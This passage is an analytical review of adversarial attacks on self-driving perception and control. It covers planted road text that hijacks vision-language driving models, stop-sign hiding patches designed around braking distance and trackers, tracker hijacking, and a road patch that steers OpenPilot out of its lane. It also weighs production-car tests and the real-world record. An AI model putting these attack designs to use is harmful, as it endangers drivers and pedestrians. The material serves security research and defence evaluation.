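Ignoring all text in the scene would stop the attack but create other dangers. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two edited street scenes. An unprotected model followed a direction on a billboard advertisement in one and drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign in the other. The paper's defence makes the model judge whether words are relevant before acting on them, and the protected model correctly dismissed the billboard. Burbano and colleagues also reject a blanket filter, because cars have to understand the signs that road workers hold up. They consider it impractical to accept only authenticated instructions on public streets, where a car can't know in advance everyone it may have to obey.

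### The reply from industry

Companies can reasonably answer that these are research systems. When Ismail asked several people in the industry about CHAI, Mobileye, which makes driving systems, replied that such an attack would matter only if a car relied solely on a vision-language-action model for sensing and control. Its own system combines several models with separate safety rules. One component proposes a route, a second checks it, and a third supplies an alternative if the check fails. For braking, this can amount to a majority vote between camera, radar and lidar. Mobileye's maps also help identify a new sign that other drivers have not followed. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model.

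The argument is plausible, since radar and lidar can't read a sign and would still detect a person in front of the car. They would help less if a sign sent the car the wrong way into an empty street, because there would be no obstacle to detect and only a map or a traffic rule could reveal the error.

The evidence for these safeguards is thin, though. Mobileye was describing its own product, and Ismail's article reports no test of a written sign against a car that has them. There is some indirect support from Wong and colleagues' simulations, where the GPS rule kept TCP's car in its lane. But a second sensor alone isn't enough, since Transfuser and Interfuser crashed even with a working lidar. A safeguard has to be able to overrule the driving model without depending on its interpretation of the scene.

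The claim about production cars dates from February 2026 and may soon be out of date. NVIDIA had reported its road tests of Alpamayo-R1 by then. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, Alvaro Cardenas, who worked on CHAI, expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots.

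## Whether a missed stop sign leads to a missed stop

In a modular driving system, a car that fails to detect a stop sign will run it only if the later stages don't correct the error. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang and colleagues tested how often that happens. None of the published attacks made the car run a stop sign in their main test. Nguyen and colleagues give this result as a central reason for testing attacks on moving cars.

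### Printed signs and simulated drives

Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs using three published attacks: the sticker team's design for YOLO v2, patterns from *Seeing isn't Believing* for YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, and a later method called FTE for YOLO v3 and v5. They put each sign at the roadside and filmed it with a phone along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4. They divided this approach into nine stretches, most of them 5 metres long, and measured how often the detector found the sign in each.

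They then used these detection rates in a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator removed the sign from a random 60% of the detector's results at that distance. The detector was part of a complete driving system with a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and standard controllers. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), ten times at each speed.

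| Attack and detector | Attacked sign missed | Clean sign missed | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is a plain average over the nine stretches, and it overstates the effect of the stickers. In the five stretches beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 never found the clean sign either, but the average counts the misses there as successes for the attack. Between 5 and 20 metres, it missed the stickered sign in 33.1% of frames and the clean one in 32.5%. The paper doesn't print the averages for the clean sign, but they can be calculated from its detection rates. The car stopped for the stickered sign mainly because the stickers had almost no effect at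 the distances that mattered for stopping.

YOLO v5 is a better test of the later stages. At distances of 5 to 35 metres, the attack raised the share of frames in which YOLO v5 missed the stop sign from about 10% to 27%, but the car still stopped every time.

The zeros may also cover fewer speeds than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues repeat these results alongside those of their improved attacks, they leave out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. They say they include only settings in which the car never ran a clean sign, so it apparently sometimes ran one in the omitted settings.

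### The braking point and the tracker

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, hard braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 13.4²/12, or about 15 metres. At 25 mph it takes about 10 metres, and at 35 mph about 20. Once the car is closer to the stop line than its stopping distance, it can't stop in time even if it detects the sign. To cause a violation, an attack has to keep the sign's detection from reaching the planner before that point.

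The tracker makes it difficult for a missed stop sign to cause a missed stop. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the tracker's two thresholds. The tracker starts a track after the detector finds an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track after the detector misses the object in R consecutive frames. Wang and colleagues list H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu Apollo, H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware (another open-source driving system), and H = 4 and R = 40 for a tracker from the research literature. Some production cars also store signs, but by different rules.

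Suppose the tracker is already following the sign, and the detector then misses it in 90% of frames, independently each time. The chance that the detector misses the sign in 6 given consecutive frames is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and in 40 it is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car travels 27 metres in 40 frames, so the attack would have to hide the sign continuously from 42 metres away to 15.

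An attack can also prevent the track from starting, but the older attacks were weakest at the distances that mattered most. With the pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing*, YOLO v3 missed the sign in 62% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in only 10% at 15 to 20 metres, the last stretch before the braking point. At 30 mph, the car records seven or eight frames in those 5 metres. The detector finds the sign in nearly all of them, which is enough for the car to start a track and brake.

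Jia and colleagues calculate that an attack needs a success rate above 98% to erase a tracked object when R is 60, because one detection in 60 frames preserves the track. This calculation holds only if the misses are spread out. If a detector misses a sign in 60 consecutive frames and then finds it in the next 60, the tracker loses the sign even though the attack's success rate is only 50%. Real misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Wang and colleagues' simulator removed detections independently, which breaks up these runs and may have made the older attacks look weaker than they are.

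Their result also depends on hard braking. A car at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop if it brakes at a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, and YOLO v5 missed the FTE sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres. With this gentler braking, the unimproved attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The attack may not have caused all of these violations, because YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, and the paper reports no runs with a clean sign for this test.

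### A pattern designed for the approach

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier attackers had used expectation over transformation with sign sizes drawn evenly from a chosen range, but a camera in a moving car doesn't record all sizes equally often. In a pinhole camera, a sign of width L at distance D has an apparent size of

s = f · L / D

where f is the focal length in pixels. A car that starts at distance D₀ and drives at a constant speed v, with a camera that records η frames a second, has recorded this many frames by the time the sign reaches size s:

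F = (D₀ − f·L/s) · η/v

The derivative gives the number of frames per unit of apparent size:

dF/ds = η·f·L / (v·s²)

When a car approaches a sign at constant speed, the camera records many more frames in which the sign is small, with the number at each pixel width s proportional to 1/s². With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide appears 15 pixels wide at 50 metres. It reaches 30 pixels after the next 25 metres, 60 after another 12.5 and 120 after another 6.25. Widths from 60 to 120 pixels make up 14% of the frames in this approach, but an attacker who samples widths evenly from 15 to 120 pixels devotes 57% of the optimisation to them.

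The redesigned attack, SysAdv, draws sign sizes according to the 1/s² rule. It uses only sizes that correspond to distances between the braking point and the furthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign. The new size distribution alone raised the violation rate by 20 percentage points on average, and the limited range alone raised it by 28. Together they raised it by about 70 points, from zero in every setting to the following rates.

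| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | not reported |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The 10% is one run out of ten, and the attack achieved it only after Wang and colleagues added a term that smooths the pattern. Higher speeds help the attacker because the car must start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

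They also applied the redesign to a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector. The average collision rate rose from 47% with the original shirt to 82% with the redesigned one. The 47% contradicts the paper's general claim that earlier attacks had no system-level effect, which holds only for its stop-sign tests with hard braking. But the paper gives no collision rates for people in ordinary clothes. With YOLO v2, the car hit the person in every run at 30 and 35 mph with either shirt, but at those speeds it apparently could not stop reliably even for a clean sign.

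So the older attacks failed partly because of a design problem that an attacker can fix. However, SysAdv is a white-box attack, and Wang and colleagues never tested it on a complete real car. It did less well in a later outdoor test, in which Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026, *AdROD*) stuck a printed SysAdv patch on a stop sign and approached it with a camera mounted on a vehicle. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres. The detector then missed the sign in 78% of frames at 12 to 8 metres and in all frames at 8 to 4 metres. To stop at the sign from 30 mph, a car would have had to start braking before the patch began to work.

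The same group's simulated car did miss stops, more often as its speed rose from 20 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, it missed over 50% of stops when the group moved the patch's brightness 60% of the way towards that of the surroundings, and a little over 10% when the brightness matched fully. The car needed only three detections within a short time to begin stopping, so the simulated patch must have worked from further away than the printed one.

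### Using the tracker against the car

Because a tracker retains objects, an attacker can also make it retain a false position. In what Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking, a patch on a vehicle removes the correct box from the detector's output and adds a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker assigns the shifted box to the vehicle's existing track and estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways. When the detector recovers, the vehicle may be too far from its predicted position to match that track. The false track then continues for up to R frames, and the vehicle has no track of its own until the detector has found it in H frames.

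With H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames a second, a parked vehicle could appear to move into the car's path for two seconds, long enough to trigger emergency braking. A vehicle directly ahead could disappear from the tracker for 0.2 seconds. When the attack controlled three consecutive frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time.

These were digital attacks on 20 hand-picked video clips, and "success" was measured by whether the tracker lost the vehicle, not whether a car braked or crashed. At 30 mph, a car travels less than 3 metres in 0.2 seconds, so such a brief disappearance is probably much less dangerous than the false vehicle.

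Wu and colleagues' defence generates random variants of the detector while the car drives, so an attacker can't optimise a patch against the exact version in use. To save computing time, one mode runs these variants only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. In simulation, this mode prevented all missed stops up to 35 km/h and rarely failed at 40 km/h. It can't respond if the ordinary detector never finds the sign, because there is no tracked object to disappear. SysAdv would be most dangerous in this case, if a printed version could hide the sign from the start of the approach.

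### Stop signs on T-shirts

Appearing attacks also have to last long enough to affect the car. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a car in CARLA stop for pedestrians whose T-shirts showed a red flower with a hidden stop-sign pattern. They needed a driving model that stops at stop signs and keeps driving where there are none. Only SimLingo did so among the 27 models they checked, which suggests that a missed stop in CARLA often has causes other than an attack.

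One pedestrian wearing the pattern never made the car stop in ten runs, whether standing or walking, although stop signs appeared in SimLingo's text output more often than with a plain shirt. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern also failed to stop the car when they stood still. When they walked beside the car and stayed in its view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

Movement clearly helped, but there is little evidence that the adversarial pattern did. Two walking pedestrians with an ordinary picture of the flower stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and chance easily explains the difference between that and the five stops with the adversarial pattern. The researchers designed the pattern on YOLO v5, where it succeeded in 33% of images, compared with less than 1% for the plain flower. That advantage apparently did not transfer to SimLingo, which may simply have mistaken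 a large red flower for a stop sign.

### A road patch that allows for the steering

Attacking lane centring is a different problem, because each steering error changes the next camera image. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed their attack around this. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in many cars. It detects the lane lines, plans a path midway between them and steers along it.

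OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can change, so at 45 mph one fooled frame moves the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways. The attack has to work on many frames in a row while the car drifts. Sato and colleagues calculate the drift without running a full simulator:

1. Record one normal drive along the target road and convert each frame to a view from above.
2. Insert the patch into a frame, convert it back to the camera's view and run OpenPilot on it.
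3. Use a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where the steering command would take it.
4. Shift and rotate the next recorded frame to match the new position, and repeat from step 2 until the recording ends.
5. Change the patch so that the planned path bends further to one side across all the frames, then start again with the new patch.

The attack optimizes its patch to bend the planned path rather than to change the steering angle directly, because the controller that converts the path into a steering angle has no usable gradient. The patch looks like a dirty road repair in shades of grey, and the original lane lines remain visible on it.

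Sato and colleagues tested the attack on 40 recorded stretches of road, trying to steer the car to the left and to the right on each. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time to a hazard. At least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, in 0.9 seconds on average. With a shorter patch of 12 metres, the success rate was 66%, compared with zero for a patch optimised on random views of a single frame. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling the steering, because the weaker patch was also optimised on only one frame. A fairer comparison would have used a patch optimised on the whole recording but without the steering corrections.

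In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions. Sato and colleagues also installed OpenPilot in a Toyota Camry and drove past cardboard boxes beside the lane at 28 mph. For the attacked runs, they inserted the false lane detections from the simulation into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. The automatic emergency braking never intervened, and the lane departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same false lane lines. The experiment shows what such errors do to a real car, but not how often a real patch would cause them. The team tested printed patches only on a 1:12 model road with a stationary camera, where OpenPilot steered 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4.

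The road patch has major advantages over a stop-sign sticker because it affects every frame for several seconds and the errors it causes add up in the car's position. But it is very large, at 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long in the main tests and 70 metres long in the simulator. Sato and colleagues suggest that attackers could pose as road workers and lay it in pieces. With eight pieces, each taking two people 5 to 10 seconds to lay, the success rate was 93.8%.

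### What the attackers need to know

Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain the same driving system, study it in full and record a drive on the target road. This is typical of attacks that affect a whole car. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched 9,748 papers and found 21 that attacked a learned model and reported a failure of the whole vehicle. Most of the 21 assumed white-box knowledge of the model. Only four used black-box attacks, among them Boloor and colleagues' painted lines.

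The taxonomy separates outside attackers, who change the scene or disturb the sensors, from inside attackers, who alter the model's inputs or its training data. Most outside attacks still require the model's weights. (The taxonomy lists SysAdv as an inside attack, which seems to be a mistake, since its attacker only needs to stick a pattern on a sign.)

The best attacks use some knowledge of the rest of the driving system, although the taxonomy concludes that nearly all the attacks required none. SysAdv relies on the car's braking distance and the range at which its detector finds a sign, and the road patch relies on a model of the car's motion. An attacker could estimate these from the car's specifications or by testing another car of the same type, without seeing the source code.

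The 21 papers can't show how often fooling a model leads to dangerous driving, because the selection excluded papers that reported no vehicle failure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also found little research into why so many model errors have no effect on the car.

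## Tests on real vehicles and the record from public roads

Carmakers keep their sign-recognition software secret, so outsiders have to test it by driving cars past altered signs. In the largest such test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, several SysAdv researchers tried three published hiding attacks on four production cars.

### Four cars on a car park roof

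The team tested four borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, it names five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but does not say which four it tested. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limit signs, and one recognises both, which gives five pairings of car and sign type.

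The sticker team tested three attacks: its own design, the pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE. The team had no access to the cars' software, so it designed each pattern twice, once using YOLO v5 as a substitute detector and once using Faster R-CNN. The three attacks, two substitutes and five pairings made 30 combinations. For each combination, the team drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away.

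An attack counted as successful if the car did not show its driver a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit just after passing the sign. The timing differed because these cars display a new speed limit only once they are halfway past the sign. The team did not test whether any car braked or changed speed. Without an attack, the cars displayed every sign in every run.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
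|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognises both types of sign. The team reported the weakness to the manufacturer but could not find out why this car was easier to fool than many research detectors. FTE failed on all four cars, although it had fooled an unnamed production car in its own paper.

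Poor copying probably doesn't explain the failures. The team had to rebuild all three attacks from their descriptions, but its versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the detectors they were designed for. Still, the 51.6% and 6.67% are not directly comparable, because they have different units. For example, the 18.9% for the stickers is the share of outdoor video frames in which they hid a sign from Faster R-CNN, while the 6.67% is a share of whole encounters with a sign.

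Three runs are also very few for a single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. The team argues that more runs would probably not change the results, because no combination gave mixed outcomes. Together, the 84 failures across the 28 unsuccessful combinations are stronger evidence. If all 28 had the same true success rate, it would almost certainly be below 4%.

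The claim that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is overstated, because it counts every car sold by all five possible brands. The team tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Signs that stay in memory

The team then investigated why the attacks did so badly. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there in every run. They had stored the sign's type and position, and deleted this record only after passing that position. An object tracker, by comparison, typically drops a lost object within about three seconds. The fourth car, which recognises only stop signs, never kept the sign in memory.

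With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach, because a single detection stores the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. The team turned this into two formulas. It divides the approach into n stretches and measures the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each, hᵢ for a hiding attack and aᵢ for an appearing attack. The predicted success rates per encounter are

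hiding:  ∏ hᵢ^(m/n)

appearing:  1 − ∏ (1 − aᵢ)^(m/n)

with m = d/(v·t). Here d is the distance at which the system normally detects the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The number m is therefore how many separate chances the system has to store it.

An encounter might have five stretches with one chance in each, so that m/n is 1. If a hiding attack and an appearing attack both succeed in 50% of the frames in every stretch, the hiding attack works in 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of encounters and the appearing attack in 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%.

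Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next, which is doubtful because glare or a bad print can affect a whole approach. If an attack worked in all five stretches on half of the approaches and in none on the other half, both rates would be 50%. Real attacks probably fall between full independence and this case, so the formulas are likely to exaggerate the gap.

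The team filmed printed signs outdoors and ran the footage through research detectors. It then applied the hiding formula to these signs, averaging over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and a range of values for t.

| White-box attack | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Predicted encounters in which it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
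| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres, and that weak range is enough to make the attack fail. In tests on six other detectors, the three attacks succeeded on average in 39.1% of frames but in only 12.6% of predicted encounters.

The hiding attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeds in more frames than its appearing attack, but when the car's memory is taken into account, the formulas predict success in 45.1% of encounters for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. After transfer to other detectors, the predictions fall to 12.4% and 64.2%. False signs may therefore be more dangerous than hidden ones for cars with this memory, but the team did not test appearing attacks on the four cars.

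Memory is probably not the only reason for the failures. The one car without it displayed the stop sign despite all six attacks, and both successes were against a car that has it. The scoring may have had an effect similar to that of memory on the car without it, if even a brief display during the approach counted against the attack. Poor transfer from the substitute detectors is at least as plausible a cause.

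The low speed also made the attacks less likely to succeed. The car park's limit was 5 mph. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the system needs one second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph and fewer than four at 30 mph. For an attack that succeeds in 80% of frames, the formula predicts success in 0.7% of encounters at 5 mph and 44% at 30 mph. The 6.67% may therefore be too low for normal roads.

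### Earlier demonstrations on single cars

Other researchers had already fooled individual production cars. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They worked at Harman, a car electronics supplier, and knew nothing about the car's software. They restricted the changes to shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage.

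Researchers designed about 1,500 signs using their own classifiers and showed them on a television screen to a camera at different angles. They then ran the pictures through a classifier they had not used in the design, and kept as candidates for printing only the signs that fooled it in more than 90% of the views. On a test track in the Negev desert, a car drove past the selected signs at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's sign recognition on almost every lap.

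The 40% is a share of signs that had passed two rounds of selection, not of encounters. It also includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues had not expected and could not explain. Signs that the car ignored count as failures, although they would have counted as successes in the later study of four cars. The two results are therefore compatible. A determined attacker with a test car can find some signs that work on it, but patterns taken from published papers usually fail on a car that their designers never tested.

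Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* describes attacks on a Tesla running 2018 software. The team first took control of the Autopilot computer through a software vulnerability, which Tesla has since fixed. They could then feed in their own images and read the network's outputs. This was much more access than Morgulis and colleagues had, but an attacker would need it only on a test car.

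The easiest target was the automatic wipers, which used a camera to detect rain. An image on a television screen switched them on. In a reply quoted by Electrek, Tesla said drivers would not encounter a screen directly in front of the windshield. The team had suggested that the screen could more realistically be mounted on the back of another vehicle, since taxis in China already carry advertising displays there.

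To make the car lose a real lane line, the team had to put so much material around the line that a driver would notice, and it concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust in this respect. Creating a false line was easier, since a few small stickers on the ground at a junction made the car detect a lane that led towards the oncoming side.

It is less certain how far the car followed the false lane. The team writes that its experiment succeeded but gives no number of runs or success rate. Morgulis and colleagues, who discuss the work, say that nobody had yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla called the attack unrealistic. The same article wrongly states that stickers on a stop sign had tricked a self-driving car. Eykholt and colleagues had tested a classifier on pictures of signs, and no car acted on its output.

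In 2020, McAfee showed that a misread sign could change a car's speed. Its researchers first used stickers designed by an algorithm to make two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, misread a 35 mph sign. They then removed stickers one by one and found that a single piece of black tape, about 5 centimetres long, was enough. With the tape on the "3", the car displayed a limit of 85 mph. If the driver then engaged the adaptive cruise control in a particular way, the car began to accelerate towards that speed. In the test, the driver braked long before the car reached 85 mph.

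The tape is hardly an adversarial pattern, since it needed no optimisation and makes the "3" look more like an "8". This supports Gilmer and colleagues' argument that an attacker usually has simpler options than a computed perturbation. The weakness was limited to an older Mobileye camera. A 2020 car with a newer version did not misread the sign, although McAfee tested it only briefly. McAfee called the work "highly academic", and its head of threat research, Steve Povolny, told Dark Reading that the team was not predicting that attackers would drive cars off the road.

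### Attacks compared on a small car

Experiments in which an attack might cause a collision rarely use full-size cars. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tests OpenPilot in a simulator because road tests are expensive and could injure people. Small research cars are a compromise because they have real cameras and motors but pose little danger.

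In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared several kinds of attack on the same small car. They tested each attack in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. The table shows how far each attack moved the steering value from its normal average and how much it slowed the car's computer.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Extra processing time per frame | Fall in frame rate |
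|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| False steering commands | 0.72 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Projected gradient descent on the image | 0.42 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Replacement of the camera image | 0.34 | 9% | 0.8% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | none | none |
| Fast gradient sign method on the image | 0.27 | 24% | 21.1% |
| Random noise on the image | 0.20 | 8% | 1.2% |
| Dropped frames | 0.08 | 25% | 74.8% |
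| Delayed frames | 0.07 | 1,317% | 75.4% |

The projected lane lines moved the steering as much as the one-step pixel attack did, and they were the only attack in the table that required no access to the car's software. Among the attacks that did require access, falsifying the steering commands had the largest average effect, but the effect varied so much between runs that it was not statistically significant.

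The iterative attack increased the computer's processing time per frame about 35-fold, even though Nguyen and colleagues applied it only to every third frame. This confirms on real hardware that an attack that takes many gradient steps is too slow for a moving car, at least on a small computer. The one-step method was fast enough to run in real time.

Neither pixel attack was faint. The perturbation limit was 1 on a scale on which the network's inputs have a standard deviation of about 1, which corresponds to roughly 57 of the 255 brightness steps. The iterative attack started from random noise of up to that size and then took ten steps of 0.01, so the optimisation could move each value by only a tenth of the limit. Most of the perturbation was therefore random noise, and its larger effect on the steering is weak evidence that iterative attacks are better at steering a car. (An excerpt from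 the logs gives a limit of 0.3, which would make the optimised part more important.)

Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a monitoring program could tell the attacks apart. The program could detect the iterative attack from the processing time and the dropped frames from the frame rate. The projected lines change neither, because the computer processes the image normally and the extra lines really are on the road. The experiment did not measure whether the car left its lane or hit anything.

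### A screen on the vehicle ahead

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious version of Tencent's idea of a screen on the back of another vehicle. The attacker tries to lead the victim's car to a different destination without a crash. The attacker drives ahead of the car and watches it through a rear camera, and the attacker's system changes the pattern on the screen whenever the car doesn't turn as the attacker intended.

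In the CARLA simulator, this worked on 34 of 39 routes against each of two end-to-end models, SimLingo and TCP. The result for TCP is surprising because Wong and colleagues' road patches could not steer it out of its lane while its GPS rule was active. The difference may arise because a screen that travels with the victim stays in view much longer than a patch on the road, or because the models tend to follow the vehicle in front. The table of results includes no runs behind a vehicle with a blank screen, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

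Sun and colleagues also ran TCP on a Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car, with a phone as the screen. They always instructed the car to go straight, and without a pattern its steering averaged about +1 degree. In one room, the pattern for "left" moved the average to −20.5 degrees and the one for "right" moved it to +13.1. In another room with different light, the pattern for "right" gave an average of +10.0 degrees. The pattern for "straight" worked well in the second room (+0.2 degrees), but in the first the car steered slightly left (−5.3).

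This is good evidence that a displayed pattern can steer an end-to-end model through a real camera. It does not show that an attacker could hijack a car on a real road, because the small car followed a short sequence of patterns with no destination or traffic to deal with, and the attackers had the model's weights. Burbano and colleagues' test of written signs on a robot car has similar limits. UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports that the signs worked in good and bad light, but that tests in heavy rain were still to come.

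### Full-size vehicles in 2025

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, used a full-size research vehicle to test attacks on a network that maps road edges and lanes from the car's cameras as it drives. Such networks tend to draw roads as symmetrical. Without any attack, one such network, MapTR, drew the road as symmetrical in 31 of 100 recorded scenes where only one side branched off or merged.

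An attacker can trigger this error with a flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside, making a fork disappear from the map or a turn seem to begin too early. The flashlight attack needs no knowledge of the network's weights, while the patch is a white-box attack. On recorded drives, the attacks made up to 44% of the targeted routes unreachable on the map. In other cases, up to 27% of the planned paths ran into the real edge of the road. Lou and colleagues also produced map errors on the research vehicle in five real places, but they did not test whether the rest of the system would stop the vehicle from driving into a kerb.

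There seems to be no published test of an optimised pattern against a production car with an end-to-end driving model. The closest is an informal 2025 experiment with Tesla's end-to-end system, Full Self-Driving. After the YouTuber Mark Rober filmed a Tesla driving through a wall painted to look like the road ahead, a Tesla owner, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with two vehicles. InsideEVs reports that a Model Y did not detect the wall in several attempts, and Paul had to brake each time. The enthusiast site Tesla Oracle reports that a Cybertruck with newer software stopped (*Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails*, 2025).

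The Cybertruck also had better cameras, so the test doesn't show whether the software made the difference. A painted wall also isn't an adversarial perturbation in the narrow sense, since it might briefly fool a human driver too. But the simulated cars in *Fail2Drive* failed in a similar way, driving into a wall with an image of a road on it, and the Model Y's failure makes that result harder to dismiss as a fault of the simulator.

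### Cones on robotaxis

The best-documented deliberate interference with driverless cars on public roads used traffic cones rather than adversarial patterns. In July 2023, members of a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel put cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. Taylor (2023) reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group was campaigning against the expansion of the two services and showed the method in a TikTok video. Mission Local, which accompanied members on their fourth night out in a week, explains that the cars stop because they treat a cone as a sign of an emergency.

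The cars correctly perceived a real cone. The protesters exploited a cautious rule, so a more accurate detector would not have helped. They needed neither a computer nor knowledge of the model, and the method worked on two companies' cars. The sign-hiding attacks that failed in 28 of 30 combinations are a worse choice than a cone for anyone who only wants to disrupt traffic.

The protesters also wanted people to see what they were doing. One organiser said in a report published by KQED that the group chose the cone because it made a funny picture. An attacker who hoped to cause a crash and escape blame would want to hide the attack, so the protests are a poor guide to how visible it would be.

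### Crashes and missing evidence

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a crash to a crafted adversarial pattern. This conclusion is based on research papers and press reports, which are weaker evidence than a systematic search of crash databases and regulators' files would be.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare. Journalists covered the cone protests within days, and a crash caused by stickers on a sign would probably attract much more attention if anyone recognised the cause. One would also expect these attacks to be rare because it is much easier to remove a sign or stop a car with a cone.

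But the clean record is almost no evidence of what would happen if somebody tried an attack. If cars had passed 1,000 well-made adversarial signs without a crash, the risk of a crash per encounter would probably be below 0.3%. Nobody knows how many such signs have stood on public roads. The number may be close to zero, and then the record would set no limit on the risk. The record also comes largely from older systems. A car with a modular system and a sign memory may resist attacks that would work on an end-to-end model, or the reverse.

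Some attacks could also have gone unnoticed. Few drivers would report that a speed limit had failed to appear on the dashboard. After a crash involving a driver-assistance system, investigators may reasonably blame the driver for not braking, and by then the attacker may have removed the pattern. The car's performance logs might also look normal, as they did with Nguyen and colleagues' projected lines. To identify a pattern as the cause, an investigator would have to run the car's own software on the camera recording with and without the pattern, which usually only the manufacturer could do.
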